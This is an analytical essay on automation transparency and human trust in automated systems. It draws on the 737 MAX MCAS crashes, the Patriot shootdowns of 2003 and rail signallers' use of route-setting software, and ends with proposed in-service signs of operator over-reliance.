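Boeing moved the engines on the 737 MAX to save fuel, which changed how the aircraft handled. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft feel like its predecessor. According to Barshi's *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents*, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, imitating the older model's pitching behaviour and the force a pilot feels in the control column. This is transparency in the older sense, because pilots would never think about MCAS if it worked.

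On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain pulled it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. Quartz reported that this happened more than 20 times. At one point the captain handed control to his co-pilot, who didn't realise how hard he had to fight the aircraft. It crashed into the sea less than 15 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar struggle, also killing everyone on board.

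In its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the US House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing for removing references to MCAS and leaving pilots uninformed about it. The Lion Air crew therefore had no basis for deciding how far to trust the system.

The pilots learned little more from the cockpit. An alert should have warned them that the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The committee also faulted Boeing for not being open about this. The wheels beside the pilots' knees turned whenever MCAS moved the tail, but they also turn during normal flight, so seeing them move wasn't enough to identify the problem.

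Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond correctly. The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. The test pilots had only that movement to deal with, while the accident crews also had a stall warning and messages about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Interface tests should therefore simulate the cause of a fault and let all its symptoms appear, because simulating a single symptom makes the fault look easier to diagnose than it is.

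### How much a better display would have helped

In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". They drew lessons for nuclear power, where two of them had run experiments with control-room crews. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) had argued that operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does, and the Lion Air crew could do neither.

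The missing alert might not have been enough. "Angle of attack sensors disagree" would have identified the faulty reading, but pilots who had never heard of MCAS would still have had to guess why it was making the nose drop. A hypothetical message such as "Automatic trim is pushing the nose down. Its sensor may be wrong." would connect the faulty sensor to the nose-down trim. Nobody has tested such a message with crews in the same emergency.

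The second accident suggests a limit to what information alone could achieve. By then, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail, as the procedure required. They then found they couldn't move the tail by hand. The recorded data imply that they restored power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again.

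Christianson and colleagues blame misplaced trust in the software "at multiple levels", including at Boeing and the regulator. Their claim that erroneous code caused the accidents is less convincing, because the House committee found that the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, which is a flaw in the design rather than the code. Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the SAT model, told Congress that bad design encourages accidents. In a recording broadcast by Schaper, she said, "It's very hard to train for bad designs."

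A lack of transparency explains much of the crews' confusion, but that confusion was so deadly because the software could act repeatedly on data from one sensor. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft. Because these changes came together, later safe flights can't show how much the alert contributes.

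### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews knew their automation and had learned to rely on it.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't getting through, so it didn't contradict the label. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

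John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, described the crews' trust as unwarranted. That description is accurate, but the crew acted as trained under a real threat of missile attack, and waiting could have killed them if the system's label had been right.

A label such as "anti-radiation missile" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The display could also have shown the basis for the classification, such as speed and angle of descent, and whether the track still met those criteria. That might have given the crew a reason to hold fire for a few seconds. But the missing identification signal, the training and the broad criteria in the software also contributed, and the board could not test whether a different display would have changed the outcome.

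### Rail signallers who couldn't see the next move

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) studied signallers working on ordinary days with Automatic Route Setting, software that sets routes for trains on parts of the British railway using the timetable and rules for prioritising late trains. The software doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can intervene by setting a route first or by switching the software off for one section of track.

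Balfe and colleagues watched 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of the system, for 90 minutes at a time. An observer noted what the signaller was doing every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring and 9% intervening, but intervention ranged from 1% to 19%. The researchers then compared signallers who intervened most with those who intervened least at similar workstations.

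Signallers who intervened less reported more trust in the software than those who intervened more, and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Most signallers considered it less competent than themselves, and they agreed that it performed well on normal days and badly during disruption. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more to trust in real control rooms than in laboratories, where experimenters have mostly found that reliability drives trust.

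The result is only suggestive. The comparison involved 13 people and 19 questions, and was repeated for monitoring and for time not spent signalling, with slightly different groups. About 3 of these 57 tests would reach significance by chance, and 9 did. A person's answers tend to be correlated, so chance results can also come in clusters. One signaller intervened at very different rates on two trouble-free days at the same workstation, so a single session may not show how a person usually works.

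Signallers who intervened less were also more likely to agree that the software "gives explicit information on its intended actions", even though they all used software that doesn't show its next route. People who are comfortable with a system may rate its display as informative because they can already predict what it will do. A designer who used that question to measure transparency would partly be measuring users' experience with the system or how much they like it.

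Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but they didn't record whether the software was about to make a good decision. Some signallers may have stepped in early to prevent a delay. They also didn't test whether people who said they understood the software really did. Signallers who trusted the software more spent more time on other things, which could be a sensible use of a reliable system or the start of complacency.

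### Recent flights with autonomous aircraft

In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that the usual models of trust are too static, because people's trust, the level of trust they need and their behaviour all change with conditions.

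This improves on a single questionnaire after a flight. The analysis covers normal autonomous operation, so it can show how trust develops while things go well but not whether people would catch a serious fault. Three of the five researchers work for Ribbit, which develops autonomous aircraft.

### Why accidents can't choose between two displays

Investigators study crashes in far more detail than uneventful flights, but they need records from both to tell whether an alert is linked to accidents. Suppose they find a confusing alert in 8 of 10 accidents. If crews who had the same faults but landed safely also saw it 8 times in 10, the alert made no difference to the outcome. If those crews saw it only 2 times in 10, the odds of an accident were 16 times as high with the alert, though the crews might also have differed in other ways.

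The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the powered trim and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance log entry left out the continuous stall warning and the procedure they had used to regain control. A fuller entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground. Both crews had the same cockpit display, so their different outcomes are evidence that more than the display mattered.

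Success stories are also a selected sample, because squadrons share videos of rescued students but not of pilots who kept the system on for three years and never needed it.

Christianson and colleagues recommend phasing in military AI so that operators get used to it and problems come to light. An airline that phases in a new display can also make a fairer comparison. If it first fits the display to a randomly chosen half of its aircraft, it can compare how crews use the planner with and without the display over the same months. There will be too few accidents to compare, but the airline can see whether crews with the display check the planner's advice less or accept more bad advice.

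### Signs to watch for in service

Christianson and colleagues also argue for monitoring both operators and software. Air forces already monitor operators by regularly evaluating aircrew. A diversion planner could record most of the necessary data automatically. Each sign below has both a harmless and a worrying explanation, so it justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the pilots are at fault.

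| Sign | What to record | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots check less | How often they open the source data | Complacency | The planner has improved |
| Acceptance is the same in all conditions | Acceptance with fresh and with old data | Pilots aren't distinguishing good advice from bad | Accepting is the better choice in both conditions |
| Workarounds | Criteria that pilots relax, actions they take before the software can | Pilots are steering the planner towards the answer they want | Pilots know something the planner doesn't |
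| Functions switched off | When, where and in which units | Early faults have caused lasting distrust | The function doesn't suit that type of flight |
| Smaller safety margins | How close pilots come to an automatic intervention | Pilots are relying on the system to save them | Better information lets them fly more precisely |

A falling check rate is hard to interpret without the planner's error rate. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 60% of errors. If pilots check 60% of recommendations at random, they miss about 13 errors per 1,000 recommendations. If they check only 20%, they miss about 18. But if the planner's error rate has also halved, they miss about 9 at the lower check rate, fewer than when they checked 60%.

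To estimate the error rate, the airline can rerun past recommendations with the weather and airport notices that later turned out to be correct. If the planner would now choose a different airport, the original recommendation probably relied on bad data. Rerunning won't reveal errors caused by factors the planner always ignores, such as icing, so experienced captains should also review a random sample of recommendations.

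The acceptance rate becomes informative when the airline splits it by conditions. Suppose the planner is right 95% of the time with fresh weather data and 65% with old data. Pilots accept 180 of 200 recommendations based on fresh data and 176 of 200 based on old data. Acceptance drops by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −4 to 8), while the planner's accuracy drops by 30. If accepting bad advice is ten times as harmful as refusing good advice, pilots should refuse most recommendations based on old data unless a check supports them. In that case, these figures suggest that the display isn't making the age of the data clear. If both mistakes are equally harmful, accepting nearly everything may be reasonable.

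The circumstances in which operators work around a function or switch it off often point to the cause. If signallers keep setting routes by hand at one junction, the software's rules may be wrong there. If a unit switches off collision avoidance only in formation flights, the engineers should look for nuisance activations when aircraft fly close together. If a unit never switches the system on, its pilots may need to see how it performs now. The F-16 researchers combined surveys with interviews and passed what they learned to the engineers, who used it to improve the system.

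Monitoring can change what pilots do. If managers reward high check rates, pilots may open every weather report without reading it, and the recorded rates will rise while becoming less useful. The airline could guard against this by occasionally planting a wrong recommendation in simulator training and comparing how many of those errors pilots catch with how often they check in flight.
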